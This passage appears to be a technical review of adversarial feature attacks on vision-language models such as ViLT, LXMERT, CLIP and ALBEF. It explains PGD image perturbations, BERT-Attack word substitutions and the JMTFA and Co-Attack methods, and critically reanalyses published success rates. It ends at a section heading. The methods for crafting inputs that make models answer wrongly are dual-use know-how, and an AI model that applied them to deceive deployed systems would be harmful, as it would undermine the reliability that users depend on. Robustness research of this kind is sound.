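# Feature attacks on vision-language models: success rates for image, text and combined perturbations, and how they compare with paraphrase

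## Encoders, perturbations and how success is counted

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that relates images to text. It may find the caption that fits a photograph, sort pictures into categories named in words, or answer a question about a scene. It first turns each input into vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A feature is an internal vector or part of one. Small, deliberate changes to the input can shift the features enough to make the model wrong where it was previously right. In a feature attack, the attacker chooses the change by how far it moves the features, either instead of or in addition to how it affects the final answer.

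A VLM has two kinds of input, or modalities, so an attacker can change the image, the text or both. A one-line summary of the results might give "up to 50%" success for one modality and "up to 80%" for two, "without paraphrasing". Whether that summary is true, or even has a definite meaning, depends on how large a change the attacker may make, what counts as a success and what "paraphrasing" covers.

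### What the encoders output

An encoder is the part of a model that turns one kind of input into vectors, called embeddings. Many vision encoders are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches and compute one vector per patch. For example, ALBEF is a Salesforce model and a frequent target of these attacks. According to *Prototype-Aware Multimodal Alignment for Open-Vocabulary Visual Grounding* (2025), its vision encoder turns a picture of 256 by 256 pixels into 256 patch vectors of 768 numbers each, and adds another vector, the class token, to summarize the whole image. A text encoder computes one vector per token, which is a word or piece of a word, and one of these vectors represents the whole sentence. ALBEF puts this sentence vector at the front of the sequence. In CLIP, the sentence vector is that of the token marking the end of the sentence, according to *The CLIP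 Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023).

In theory, CLIP is the simplest design to attack because its two encoders never exchange information. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. A linear projection maps each encoder's summary vector into a shared space, where the model compares image and text by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows. Given a batch of N pairs, training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N wrong pairings. A photograph of a cat and the words "a photo of a cat" therefore end up close together.

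ALBEF has the same two encoders and a third component that mixes their outputs. In the version Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) describe in *Align before Fuse*, a 12-layer image encoder and a 6-layer text encoder feed a 6-layer multimodal encoder. In each layer of the multimodal encoder, a mechanism called cross-attention updates the word vectors using the image vectors. *Single-Stream Multi-Level Alignment for Vision-Language Pretraining* (2022) notes that both models have 24 transformer layers, but CLIP uses all of them in its separate encoders, while ALBEF uses some for mixing. ViLT (Kim, Son and Kim, 2021, *ViLT*) drops the heavy vision encoder and processes the image in the same convolution-free way as the text, so image patches and words share one sequence almost from the start.

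Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, call models like ALBEF fused and models like CLIP aligned, and these names are still used. In an aligned model, the attacker can only change where the image vector and the text vector lie relative to each other. A fused model also has a joint vector, computed from both inputs, which the attacker can move by changing either input. When either design is built on transformers, the attacker can also choose whether to move only the summary vector or the whole sequence of vectors.

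### The tasks

In image-text retrieval, the model receives an image and ranks a collection of captions, or receives a caption and ranks a collection of images. The usual measure is recall at rank 1 (R@1), the share of queries for which the top-ranked item is a correct match. On the 1,000 test images of the Flickr30K dataset, Li and colleagues report an R@1 of 95.9% from image to text and 85.6% from text to image for ALBEF. Image-to-text retrieval is easier because each image has five correct captions, while each caption has only one correct image. An attacker therefore has to keep all five captions out of first place in image-to-text retrieval, but only one image in text-to-image retrieval.

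CLIP ranks candidates by cosine similarity alone. ALBEF first shortlists candidates by the similarity of the separate image and text embeddings, then reorders the shortlist with a matching score from the multimodal encoder. An attacker who corrupts the separate embeddings can therefore keep the right caption off the shortlist, so the multimodal encoder never scores it.

In visual question answering (VQA), the model answers a question about a photograph, such as "What colour is the door?". Most systems choose from a set of common answers. Guan, Ding and colleagues (2024) use 3,129 such answers in *Probing the Robustness of Vision-Language Pretrained Models*. In visual spatial reasoning, the model judges whether a statement about where things are, such as "the cup is under the table", is true or false. In visual entailment, the model decides whether an image supports a sentence, contradicts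 it or leaves it open. Zhang and colleagues kept only the pairs whose correct label is "supports", so their attacks on this task always try to move the model away from that label.

### The general form of a feature attack

Write x for the clean input, x′ for the altered one, F for the part of the model that computes the features and D for a measure of distance. The attacker solves

maximise D(F(x′), F(x)), with x′ inside the budget around x.

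The budget is the limit on how much an attack may change. For images it is nearly always epsilon (ε), the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. For text it is K, the number of words the attack may change.

Papers choose different F and D. Zhang and colleagues measure how far image features move using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, and how far text features move using the length of the difference vector. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Set-level Guidance Attack*, compare across modalities by looking for the image whose embedding has the lowest cosine similarity to its own captions. Guan and colleagues weight the features by how much the model's attention relies on them for the prediction.

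The basic objective does not include the correct answer, which makes it convenient for tasks like retrieval that have no fixed list of labels. The attacker optimises distance in feature space, but the features can move a long way without changing the model's answer. Success therefore has to be counted separately, at the output.

### Changing the image: projected gradient descent

The standard tool for images is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes the gradient of the objective L with respect to the image, which gives, for every pixel value, the direction in which a small change raises L. Then every value moves by a fixed step α in that direction, and any value that has strayed more than ε from the original goes back to the edge of the allowed range. That return is the "projection". In symbols, each round replaces

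x′ with Clip(x′ + α · sign(∇L)),

and the attacker repeats it, ten times in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, forty in those of Guan and colleagues. An older relative, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), takes a single step.

Budgets are written as fractions of 255 because computers store each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. Papers divide these by 255 to put them on a scale from 0 to 1. A budget of ε = 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. Such a change is usually hard to notice. But the limit applies to each value separately, so an attacker can change all 442,368 values in a 384 by 384 pixel image at once, raising or lowering each as needed.

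Perturbation budgets differ between papers, so a higher success rate in one paper need not mean a better attack or a weaker model. Zhang and colleagues and Lu and colleagues allow 2/255. Guan and colleagues test 4/255 and 8/255, and raise the limit to 14/255 for one of their models, VLE. A budget of 8/255 permits a change four times as large as 2/255 does.

### Changing the text: BERT-Attack

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixels can, so text attacks have no gradient to follow in this sense and search by trial and error instead. All three of the VLM attack papers above use the search method that Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) devised for text-only models in *BERT-ATTACK*.

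It begins by ranking the words. The attacker hides one word at a time behind a mask and records how far the model's score for the correct label falls:

importance of word w = score(sentence) − score(sentence with w masked).

A masked language model, here BERT, then proposes replacements for the most important words. BERT learned by filling gaps in sentences, so its proposals fit the surrounding words. The attacker tries each candidate and stops if one makes the target answer wrongly. Otherwise, the attacker keeps the candidate that most lowers the correct answer's score and moves on to the next word.

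Li and colleagues recognised that a substitute can fit the context without keeping the meaning. In their example, if "cat" is masked in "I like the cat", a language model could just as well predict "dog". They therefore leave the original word unmasked when they use BERT to generate candidates, which keeps the candidates closer to it. For sentiment tasks only, they also remove antonyms, because BERT does not distinguish them from synonyms and replacing "bad" with "good" would flip the label.

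Papers on VLM attacks use their own measures of harm. Zhang and colleagues keep the replacement that moves the text embedding (or the joint embedding) furthest, while Guan and colleagues rank the words by attention-based relevance. The budget is K = 1 word for Zhang and colleagues and for Lu and colleagues, and up to K = 3 for Guan and colleagues. (In the BERT-Attack paper, K is the number of candidates per word.) Because the texts are short, changing three words can be a large edit, amounting to half of a six-word question.

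### Character edits, word substitutions and paraphrases

A paper may use "text perturbation" for any of several changes to a caption like "A brown dog runs along the beach", paired with a photograph of a brown dog on a beach.

A character edit can produce "A brown dgo runs along the beach." Readers can still understand the sentence, but the model may split "dgo" into unfamiliar tokens and compute quite different features.

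A word substitution could give "A brown cat runs along the beach", which is fluent and changes only one word but misdescribes the photograph. BERT-Attack could produce this caption, and an antonym filter would not catch it because cats and dogs are not opposites. The same search might equally have produced "A brown hound runs along the beach", which barely changes the meaning.

A paraphrase might read "A dog with a brown coat is running along the beach." It changes more words, but the caption still fits the picture, and every correct answer stays correct.

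"Character edit" and "word substitution" describe how the attacker changed the string, whereas calling an edit a "paraphrase" claims that it kept the meaning. A substitution may be a paraphrase, as in the hound example, or not, as in the cat example, and the budget K does not distinguish between the two. K = 1 allows the cat substitution but not the full rewording.

A success rate can therefore include cases in which the model behaved properly. When a retrieval model receives the caption about a cat, it should no longer return the photograph of the dog, but the benchmark still lists the dog as the correct match and records a successful attack. Human ratings and similarity scores are needed to determine how often the published substitutions are of this kind.

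Guan and colleagues sort earlier text attacks into character, word and sentence levels, and put paraphrases at the sentence level along with attacks that add unrelated sentences. Under this classification, their own attack is at the word level and works "without paraphrasing" in the sense that it does not rewrite the sentence. The classification does not establish whether paraphrasing would have done more or less damage.

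### What the attacker has access to

PGD uses gradients, and computing them requires the model's weights. An attack with full access to the weights and gradients is called a white-box attack. It shows what an attacker can achieve under the best conditions, which rarely hold for a commercial system with secret weights.

The alternative most often tested is a transfer attack. The attacker builds the altered input on one model, the surrogate, and then tries it on another model whose internals the attacker can't access. Lu and colleagues test this among ALBEF, TCL (a model with the same architecture as ALBEF but different training objectives) and two versions of CLIP. Papers often call this setting "black-box", a term that also covers attackers who can query the target and read its scores. The original BERT-Attack is of this second kind. It needs only repeated queries, not weights, and the average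 number of queries ranges from 16 for sentences of about eight words to 1,558 for long news articles. In the VLM papers, the choice of words depends on internal features, so the text attack needs a white-box model too, either the target or a surrogate.

### Counting success

Guan and colleagues define the attack success rate (ASR) over the inputs the model answered correctly to begin with:

ASR = (inputs right before and wrong after) ÷ (inputs right before).

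They also report adversarial accuracy, the share of the whole test set that the model gets right under attack. To see how much the measures can differ, suppose a test set has 1,000 image-text pairs. The model gets 800 right before the attack and 400 after it, all among the original 800.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 400 ÷ 800 | 50% |
| Drop in accuracy | 80% − 40% | 40 points |
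| Adversarial accuracy | 400 ÷ 1,000 | 40% |
| Error rate after the attack | 600 ÷ 1,000 | 60% |

The same experiment can therefore be reported as 40%, 50% or 60%. These figures differ more for weaker models. If the model had started with 500 right answers and kept 250, the ASR would still be 50%, but accuracy would drop by only 25 points. The 50% ASR in the original example also assumes that all 400 answers that were right after the attack were among the 800 that were right before it. Attacks sometimes turn a wrong answer right by accident. If that happened to 50 of the 400, only 350 of the original 800 stayed right, and the ASR is 450 ÷ 800, or about 56%. The ASR therefore can't be calculated from overall accuracy before and after the attack alone.

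Lu and colleagues' definition of attack success leaves open whether inputs the model already got wrong count. Zhang and colleagues label their tables "attack success rate" without defining it, and their retrieval values look more like drops in recall, measured in percentage points. For the same attack on the same version of CLIP, with the same budgets, they report 73.80, while Lu and colleagues' rerun gives 93.25. The two figures would agree if the clean R@1 was about 79%. Zhang and colleagues' image-to-text values for CLIP also rise between rank 1 and rank 5. That would be odd for a share of correct inputs, since pushing every right caption out of the top five is harder than pushing it out of first place, but it is natural for drops in recall, because there is more recall to lose at rank 5. This is an inference from the numbers, but it is strong enough that the two papers' retrieval tables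 should not be compared without converting one of them.

The number of possible answers also affects the ASR, so a 50% rate means something different on each task. If an attack only reduces the model to guessing, half of the formerly correct answers to true-or-false statements about position will still be correct by chance, and the ASR will be 50%. With 3,129 possible answers, almost none will still be correct, and the ASR will be close to 100%.

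### When both inputs change

Attacking image and text together nearly always beats attacking one of them. The more telling comparison is with what two unrelated attacks would achieve. Suppose the image attack succeeds on a share a of the inputs and the text attack on a share b, and suppose success with one tells nothing about success with the other. Both fail on a share (1 − a)(1 − b), so an attacker who tries each in turn, and is content if either works, succeeds on

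1 − (1 − a)(1 − b).

If the image and text perturbations succeed independently at rates a and b, at least one succeeds 75% of the time when a = b = 50%, and 70% of the time when the rates are 50% and 40%. Success can therefore rise from 50% to 75% without any interaction between image and text.

A combined rate above this baseline, say 80% where the formula gives 75%, suggests that the changes reinforce each other inside the model, but it doesn't prove it, because the formula assumes that the two attacks succeed independently, which may not hold for real inputs. If the image and text attacks succeed on different pairs, two 50% attacks could cover up to 100% of pairs without any reinforcement. If they succeed on mostly the same pairs, the expected rate drops towards 50%, and even a combined rate of 70% could reflect some reinforcement. The joint attack may also be better optimised than the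 single attacks. A cleaner test would count the pairs on which the joint attack succeeds but both single attacks fail.

Image and text changes can also work against each other. Zhang and colleagues show a visual entailment example in which the altered image alone turns the answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but adding an independently altered text makes the attack fail. To avoid this "1+1<1" effect, as they call it, their Co-Attack changes the text first, because words are harder to optimise, and then runs PGD on the image with the altered text in place. For CLIP, the image objective moves the image embedding away from its original position and away from the embedding of the altered caption, with three times as much weight on the second part.

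## White-box experiments on question answering and spatial reasoning

The 50% and 80% figures come from the Joint Multimodal Transformer Feature Attack (JMTFA), which Guan and colleagues published in August 2024. The attacker has the model's weights and changes the image and the question together, targeting the features the answer most depends on. Success rates in the paper range from 15.90% to 95.50%, so a single percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the model, task, budget and loss function.

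### How JMTFA chooses pixels and words

Attention weights control how much information each token, whether a word or a piece of the image, takes from every other token. A token can receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer much. JMTFA therefore multiplies each attention weight by its gradient, which measures how much the score of the model's answer would change if that weight changed. The idea comes from Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), who used it in *Generic Attention-Model Explainability* to show which words and image regions lay behind a model's decision. For a layer with attention weights A and an answer with score y, the calculation is

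Ā = average over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺, with ∇A = ∂y/∂A.

Heads are parallel sets of attention weights within one layer, ⊙ multiplies two matrices entry by entry, and ⁺ sets negative values to zero. A table of relevance scores, R, starts with every token relevant only to itself. Each self-attention layer then updates it:

R ← R + Ā · R.

Cross-attention layers have similar rules. The final table holds one score for each piece of the image (Âᵢ) and one for each word (Âₜ).

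Suppose three image patches have attention weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and gradients of 0.1, 2 and −1. Multiplying each weight by its gradient gives 0.05, 0.6 and −0.2, and the negative product becomes zero. The second patch is then by far the most relevant, although the first has a higher attention weight.

To attack the image, JMTFA uses these scores as weights in the loss:

J(i′) = ℓ(Âᵢ ⊙ f(i′, t)).

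Here i′ is the altered image, t is the text, f computes the image features, and ℓ turns the weighted features into a single number. In the example, the same shift in features counts twelve times as much in the patch scored 0.6 as in the patch scored 0.05. Projected gradient descent then changes the pixels in small steps within the budget. Guan and colleagues say the attack promotes trivial features, which mislead the model. All the target models are fused, so f depends on both the image and the text, and changing the question also changes the direction in which the pixels should move.

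To alter the text, JMTFA ranks the words by relevance (Âₜ) and starts with the highest. BERT generates 48 candidate replacements for each word, as in BERT-Attack, and a filter removes antonyms. Guan and colleagues also require a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 between the original and altered questions, but many questions with a changed meaning would probably still pass.

The printed algorithm updates the image first and then replaces words. Co-Attack, the earlier joint attack by Zhang and colleagues, uses the opposite order. Guan and colleagues add that at each iteration they try changing one input as well as both, looking for the worst case. If the attack always kept the worst case, changing both inputs would do at least as well as changing one, so one of the results below is hard to explain.

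### Models, questions and budgets

Guan and colleagues attacked four models. ViLT and VisualBERT put image and text tokens into one sequence, while LXMERT and VLE process them in two streams that exchange information through cross-attention. For image input, ViLT and VLE use patches of pixels, and VisualBERT and LXMERT use features of the regions detected by Faster R-CNN, an object detector.

The visual question answering (VQA) experiments used 5,000 questions from the validation set of VQAv2, a standard dataset built on everyday photographs. The visual spatial reasoning (VSR) experiments used 1,000 image-text pairs from a split whose concepts don't overlap with those in the training data. VLE has no version trained for spatial reasoning, so it appears only in the VQA results.

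The image budget was 4/255 or 8/255 for three of the models and 8/255 or 14/255 for VLE. The attack took 40 steps of 2/255 each. A pixel value that always moves in the same direction reaches a limit of 8/255 after four steps, so the remaining steps are mostly for finding a better combination of changes within the limit.

VLE has the highest success rate for plain JMTFA, 88.27%, but that attack used a larger pixel limit of 14/255. At 8/255, VLE's rate is 80.50%, below ViLT's 85.52% and LXMERT's 84.14% at the same limit, so the results don't show that VLE is the easiest of the four models to attack.

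Each model's rate also has a different denominator, since each started with a different set of correct answers. *Coordinated Robustness Evaluation Framework for Vision-Language Models* (2025) avoids this by using 1,000 samples from each of two datasets, one for VQA and one for visual reasoning, that ViLT, GIT and BLIP all answered correctly before the attack. This tests the three models on the same questions, but it leaves out questions that any of them answered incorrectly.

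### Results on VQAv2

The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of attacks on one input (image or text) and on both. The text attack changes up to three words. The independence baseline is the success rate expected if the two attacks acted independently, and the last column is the joint rate minus this baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Image budget | Image only | Text only | Both | Independence baseline | Difference |
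|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 4/255 | 55.75 | 50.95 | 81.48 | 78.3 | +3.2 |
| ViLT | 8/255 | 57.98 | 50.95 | 85.52 | 79.4 | +6.1 |
| VisualBERT | 4/255 | 52.93 | 37.68 | 76.07 | 70.7 | +5.4 |
| VisualBERT | 8/255 | 53.42 | 37.68 | 76.49 | 71.0 | +5.5 |
| LXMERT | 4/255 | 52.42 | 59.45 | 72.72 | 80.7 | −8.0 |
| LXMERT | 8/255 | 55.50 | 59.45 | 84.14 | 82.0 | +2.2 |
| VLE | 8/255 | 52.83 | 66.49 | 80.50 | 84.2 | −3.7 |
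| VLE | 14/255 | 68.06 | 66.49 | 88.27 | 89.3 | −1.0 |

Changing both the image and the text succeeds more often than changing either one in every row. Most of that advantage is what two separate attacks would give. For ViLT at 8/255, the joint attack gains 27.5 points over the image attack, and this separate-attack baseline accounts for 21.4 of them. The other 6.1 points may come from changes that reinforce each other. For VLE, the joint attack does not exceed the baseline at either budget.

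Each model answered roughly 3,500 to 3,900 of the 5,000 questions correctly before the attack, so the sampling error on a joint rate is about 0.6 to 0.8 points. VLE's shortfall of one point at 14/255 could easily be chance. The surpluses for ViLT and VisualBERT are too large to be chance, but they could still arise because the image and text attacks tend to work on different questions.

A larger image budget usually made little difference to the image-only attack. Doubling it from 4/255 to 8/255 added 2.2 points for ViLT, 0.5 for VisualBERT and 3.1 for LXMERT. Only VLE gained much, 15.2 points for the move from 8/255 to 14/255. More replaced words helped more consistently, as this table of text-only success rates for both tasks shows:

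| Task and model | One word | Two words | Three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, ViLT | 18.69 | 34.11 | 50.95 |
| VQAv2, VisualBERT | 28.41 | 32.74 | 37.68 |
| VQAv2, LXMERT | 33.93 | 48.69 | 59.45 |
| VQAv2, VLE | 26.54 | 51.03 | 66.49 |
| VSR, ViLT | 15.90 | 26.71 | 36.77 |
| VSR, VisualBERT | 29.86 | 30.58 | 32.00 |
| VSR, LXMERT | 25.48 | 44.11 | 59.73 |

With one replaced word, the attack succeeds on between a sixth and a third of inputs. Allowing more replacements barely raises the success rate against VisualBERT, but at least nearly doubles it against ViLT, LXMERT and VLE. Guan and colleagues write in their discussion of limitations that BERT-Attack makes no substitutions at K = 1 and so brings no improvement. This seems to conflict with their results for one replaced word, but their algorithm also uses K for the number of candidates per word, so they may mean a setting with a single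 candidate.

Guan and colleagues conclude that the text modality strongly influences how these models combine their inputs, but their success rates give this mixed support. At the largest budgets (three words for text and 8/255 for images), the text attack beats the image attack for LXMERT on both tasks and for VisualBERT on spatial reasoning, but loses in the other four comparisons. There is also no obvious way to equate the two budgets, so a different pair could reverse the order.

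Yes/no questions are the hardest to attack, partly because guesses are often right. After the joint attack, ViLT answers 28.30% of them correctly, VisualBERT 40.10% and VLE 23.00%. On questions about numbers, colours and everything else, the three models' accuracy is between 0% and 3.5%. Guan and colleagues also report that attacked models lean towards "yes", so they still get many questions right when the correct answer is "yes". A test set with fewer yes/no questions would therefore give a higher overall success rate for the same attack.

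The white-box attack on VisualBERT may also be weaker than it could be. When Guan and colleagues built altered inputs on ViLT and tried them on VisualBERT, 80.76% succeeded, compared with 76.49% of inputs built on VisualBERT itself. An attacker with VisualBERT's weights should be able to do at least as well as one without them, so VisualBERT's lower rates may reflect the difficulty of optimising through its object detector as much as any real robustness.

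### Results on spatial reasoning

Guan and colleagues found the image attack relatively weak on spatial reasoning and added a second version of JMTFA with an extra distance term in the image loss. They call this version JMTFA-MSE, after mean squared error (the average of the squared differences between two sets of numbers).

| Model | Image budget | Image only | Text only | Both | Independence baseline | Both, with distance term |
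|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 4/255 | 23.66 | 36.77 | 51.50 | 51.7 | 76.72 |
| ViLT | 8/255 | 38.37 | 36.77 | 59.30 | 61.0 | 91.90 |
| VisualBERT | 4/255 | 25.42 | 32.00 | 51.30 | 49.3 | 69.00 |
| VisualBERT | 8/255 | 26.86 | 32.00 | 53.00 | 50.3 | 86.29 |
| LXMERT | 4/255 | 24.52 | 59.73 | 53.60 | 69.6 | 89.42 |
| LXMERT | 8/255 | 37.20 | 59.73 | 53.97 | 74.7 | 91.20 |

Attacks on LXMERT succeed 59.73% of the time when they change only the text. When they also change the image, the success rate is lower, at 53.97% with the larger image budget and 53.60% with the smaller one. LXMERT is therefore an exception to Guan and colleagues' claim that changing two modalities "consistently outperforms" changing one.

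One possible explanation is that the altered image sometimes undoes the harm done by the altered text, as in the conflicts Zhang and colleagues found. A worst-case search should have kept the text-only version in those cases, so either the search covered fewer combinations than the description implies or the two columns come from different runs.

The combined attack's success rates on ViLT and VisualBERT are within three points of the independence baseline. With at most 1,000 inputs per model, the standard error on a rate near 50% is at least 1.6 points, so these results are not evidence that the image and text changes reinforce each other on this task.

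All six joint rates without the distance term lie between 51% and 60%, not far above the 50% expected if the attack reduced the model to guessing. An attack that made the model always answer "true" would also score about 50% if true and false statements were equally common among those the model had judged correctly before the attack. Guan and colleagues report a lean towards "true" after the attack. Plain JMTFA may have removed most of the models' ability to judge position, but it did little more than that.

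When only two answers are possible, a success rate of around 90% means that the model reliably gives the opposite answer. ViLT gets 91.90% of its formerly correct answers wrong, so reversing its answers on those inputs would make more than nine in ten of them right. The model therefore still has the information needed to answer correctly. Guan and colleagues say the added term measures "semantic label distance", which suggests that it ties the loss to the answer. If so, JMTFA-MSE is partly an ordinary attack on the output, and its advantage over plain JMTFA shows how far features can move without producing the wrong answer the attacker wants.

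Changing the loss raised the success rate more than adding the text attack did. For ViLT at 8/255, adding the text attack to the image attack raised the success rate from 38.37% to 59.30%, or 20.9 points. Adding the distance term to the loss raised it by another 32.6 points.

Accuracy under attack varies erratically by spatial relation. VisualBERT correctly classifies 65% of statements with "under" but none of the 63 with "in", while ViLT gets about half right for each. Guan and colleagues find no pattern that holds across models, and most relations in the published breakdown have fewer than 80 examples. When relations are grouped more broadly, accuracy under attack is mostly below 50%, although VisualBERT is still about 65% accurate on relations that fit no standard group.

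### Layers and iterations

JMTFA can target the features of any layer. Guan and colleagues compared the first, sixth and last self-attention layers in the single-stream models, and the last self-attention layer and the first and last cross-attention layers in the two-stream models. They chose the final layer of each model for their main experiments. They argue that early layers hold low-level visual detail and middle layers have too little influence on the output, while the last layer holds the features that decide the answer.

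They also varied the number of iterations from 5 to 100, using ViLT on spatial reasoning. The success rate climbed until about 40 iterations. It reached 89.94% when they attacked only the image. When they attacked both image and text, it peaked at 90.20% and then slowly declined.

These values are far above plain JMTFA's main results of 38.37% for image only and 59.30% for image and text together, so the runs probably used the distance term. If the 89.94% is an image-only rate, as the description suggests, also changing the text added only 0.26 points. That would seriously weaken the claim that attackers need both modalities, because the image alone may suffice for this task with a good enough loss. This can't be checked against the main tables, which give rates with the distance term only for the combined attack.

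### Comparison with other attacks

Guan and colleagues used Co-Attack and combinations of standard image and text attacks as baselines. The text attacks included BERT-Attack and PWWS (probability weighted word saliency), which replaces words with synonyms in an order based on each word's importance and how much the replacement changes the model's output. The table shows the main comparisons, in per cent.

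| Task and model | PGD + PWWS | PGD + BERT-Attack | Co-Attack | JMTFA | JMTFA-MSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2, ViLT | 80.69 | 78.44 | 51.05 | 85.52 | 89.02 |
| VQAv2, VisualBERT | 67.46 | 73.10 | 69.60 | 76.49 | 70.19 |
| VQAv2, LXMERT | 69.05 | 94.34 | 69.79 | 80.20 | 94.48 |
| VQAv2, VLE | 80.70 | 64.43 | 68.29 | 88.27 | 95.50 |
| VSR, ViLT | 32.82 | 31.42 | 36.39 | 59.30 | 91.90 |
| VSR, VisualBERT | 25.42 | 34.86 | 27.14 | 53.00 | 90.40 |
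| VSR, LXMERT | 36.30 | 50.36 | 39.18 | 53.97 | 91.20 |

Plain JMTFA wins everywhere except on LXMERT in VQA, where its success rate is 80.20% and PGD with BERT-Attack reaches 94.34%. Both PGD and BERT-Attack are off-the-shelf attacks that use no relevance scores. JMTFA-MSE beats the pair by 0.14 points, or about five questions. On VisualBERT in VQA, the distance term lowers the success rate and leaves JMTFA-MSE behind PGD with BERT-Attack.

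The baselines may not have been at full strength. Single-step FGSM does better than 40-step PGD in four of the fourteen comparisons where both are paired with the same text attack, although more steps within the same budget should normally help. Co-Attack succeeds on only 51.05% of ViLT's VQA inputs, less than JMTFA achieves by changing the image alone. Guan and colleagues ran the combined baselines at default settings and JMTFA at its strongest settings. Co-Attack's original budget was 2/255 for the image and one word for the text. If Guan and colleagues kept that budget, the comparison mostly measures the difference in budgets.

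A separate experiment by Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CoGA*, gives some idea of how Co-Attack performs on question answering when another group tests it. They attacked ALBEF and BLIP on VQAv2, and their own method had access only to the encoders. They used ten steps of PGD with an image budget of 8/255.

| Model | BERT-Attack (text) | PGD (image) | Co-Attack (both) | CoGA (both) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
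| ALBEF | 60.26 | 41.30 | 46.50 | 66.86 |
| BLIP | 21.04 | 15.89 | 14.24 | 44.10 |

On both models, BERT-Attack alone succeeds more often than Co-Attack, which also changes the image. On BLIP, PGD alone also does slightly better than Co-Attack. CoGA, which uses the image embedding to choose words and the text embedding to guide the pixel changes, has the highest success rate on both models. On ALBEF, its rate is 66.86%, below the 76.7% expected from combining separate text and image attacks if they succeeded independently at the rates in the table. On BLIP, the same calculation gives 33.6%, which CoGA exceeds by more than ten points.

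Wu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a photograph of two giraffes and a question about how many are visible. Replacing "seen" with "like", altering the image, and doing both together all leave the model's answer unchanged. When their method replaces "seen" with "watched" and alters the image to match, the model answers "one". They argue that text attacks work especially well on VQA because the answer depends closely on the exact question. Their results on ALBEF and BLIP fit this, but in Guan and colleagues' data the image attack is stronger for three of the four models.

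Coordinating the image and text changes also seems to help on newer models. *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests an attack designed to make the model produce a chosen text, such as "I am sorry". Removing the image perturbation, the text perturbation or their joint optimisation made the attack less effective.

### Figures in the paper that don't agree

Guan and colleagues label two success rates differently in their prose and their table. In the prose, LXMERT has the highest image-only rate, 68.06%, but the table lists that figure under VLE and shows 55.50% as LXMERT's highest. The prose also gives 80.50% as VLE's rate under the text attack. In the table, this is VLE's rate for image and text together at the smaller image budget, and the text attack alone reaches 66.49%, 14 points below the figure in the prose.

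LXMERT's joint success rate on VQAv2 is 84.14% in the main table but 80.20% in the comparison with baselines. In the breakdown by question type, LXMERT's overall accuracy falls by 59.90 points to 12.60% under attack, so its clean accuracy must have been 72.50%. An attack that lowers accuracy this far has a success rate of at least 59.90 ÷ 72.50, or 82.6%. If all the figures refer to the same settings, this is compatible with 84.14% but not with 80.20%. However, the ratio also matches the 82.62% that Guan and colleagues report for inputs built on VLE and transferred to LXMERT, so LXMERT's row in the breakdown may come from that experiment instead.

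LXMERT's row in the breakdown is also inconsistent. Its accuracy is at most 8.10% on any single type of question but 12.60% overall, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts. VisualBERT's success rate on spatial reasoning with the distance term is 86.29% in one table and 90.40% in another. Apart from the mislabelled figures, the known discrepancies in success rates are around four points, which is too small to change the general pattern but large enough to affect a comparison with the independence baseline. For instance, if 80.20% is the correct success rate for LXMERT, its small surplus over the baseline in VQA becomes a small deficit.

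If a corrected version exists, it is most likely in Guan's doctoral thesis at Macquarie University, *Towards Adversarial Robust Learning on Multimodal Neural Networks* (2025). The thesis's third chapter has almost the same title as the paper, with the models now called "discriminative". The university's public record of the thesis, posted in November 2025, contains no success rates and no mention of corrections.

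### Where "up to 50%" and "up to 80%" come from

*PRSM* (Schlegel, Weeber and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how CLIP responds to paraphrases, briefly summarizes the work of Guan and colleagues in its related-work section. It cites them for attacks "without paraphrasing" and reports success rates of "up to 50% for single-modality attacks and up to 80% for multimodal attacks".

Both figures are wrong as maximums. The highest success rates in the main tables are 68.06% when only the image is changed and 66.49% when only the text is changed. Every image-only rate on VQAv2 is above 50%, even at the smaller budgets. When both inputs are changed, plain JMTFA reaches 88.27% and the version with the distance term reaches 95.50%.

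The summary matches the results better if "up to" is changed to "about". At the smaller image budgets on VQAv2, the average success rate over the four models is 53.5% for the image attack and 77.7% for the joint attack. Schlegel and colleagues don't explain how they arrived at their figures, but the figures are consistent with rounded typical values. Even with this change, the summary doesn't match the spatial reasoning results, where image attacks stay below 39% and no joint attack without the distance term reaches 60%.

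Plain JMTFA succeeded on 52–68% of VQAv2 inputs by changing the image, 38–66% by changing three words and 73–88% by changing both. None of these rates is for CLIP, the model that Schlegel and colleagues study. VLE uses a CLIP-type image encoder, but unlike CLIP, all four models are fused.

Guan and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's size and its robustness, and *Seeing is Deceiving* (2024) cites JMTFA as an indication that the two don't correlate. Four models are very few for such a conclusion, especially since they also differ in architecture and image processing, and VLE had a different budget.

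The models are also old, with LXMERT and VisualBERT dating from 2019, ViLT from 2021 and VLE from 2023. For VQA, they pick from a fixed list of answers. The rates don't describe current systems, which are far larger and write their own answers. Guan and colleagues leave generative models to future work. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026), which tests image attacks on LLaVA-1.5 and PrismVLM, reports that models that answer in free text have proved harder to attack. It describes the results of white-box attacks on VQA so far as unsatisfactory compared with those on image classification.

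## White-box experiments on retrieval and entailment

Two years before JMTFA, Zhang and colleagues made the first systematic comparison of feature attacks on VLMs. They varied which input the attacker changes and, separately, which features the attacker tries to move. The comparison led them to develop Co-Attack, a method that coordinates the image and text changes.

### Which input to change, and which features to move

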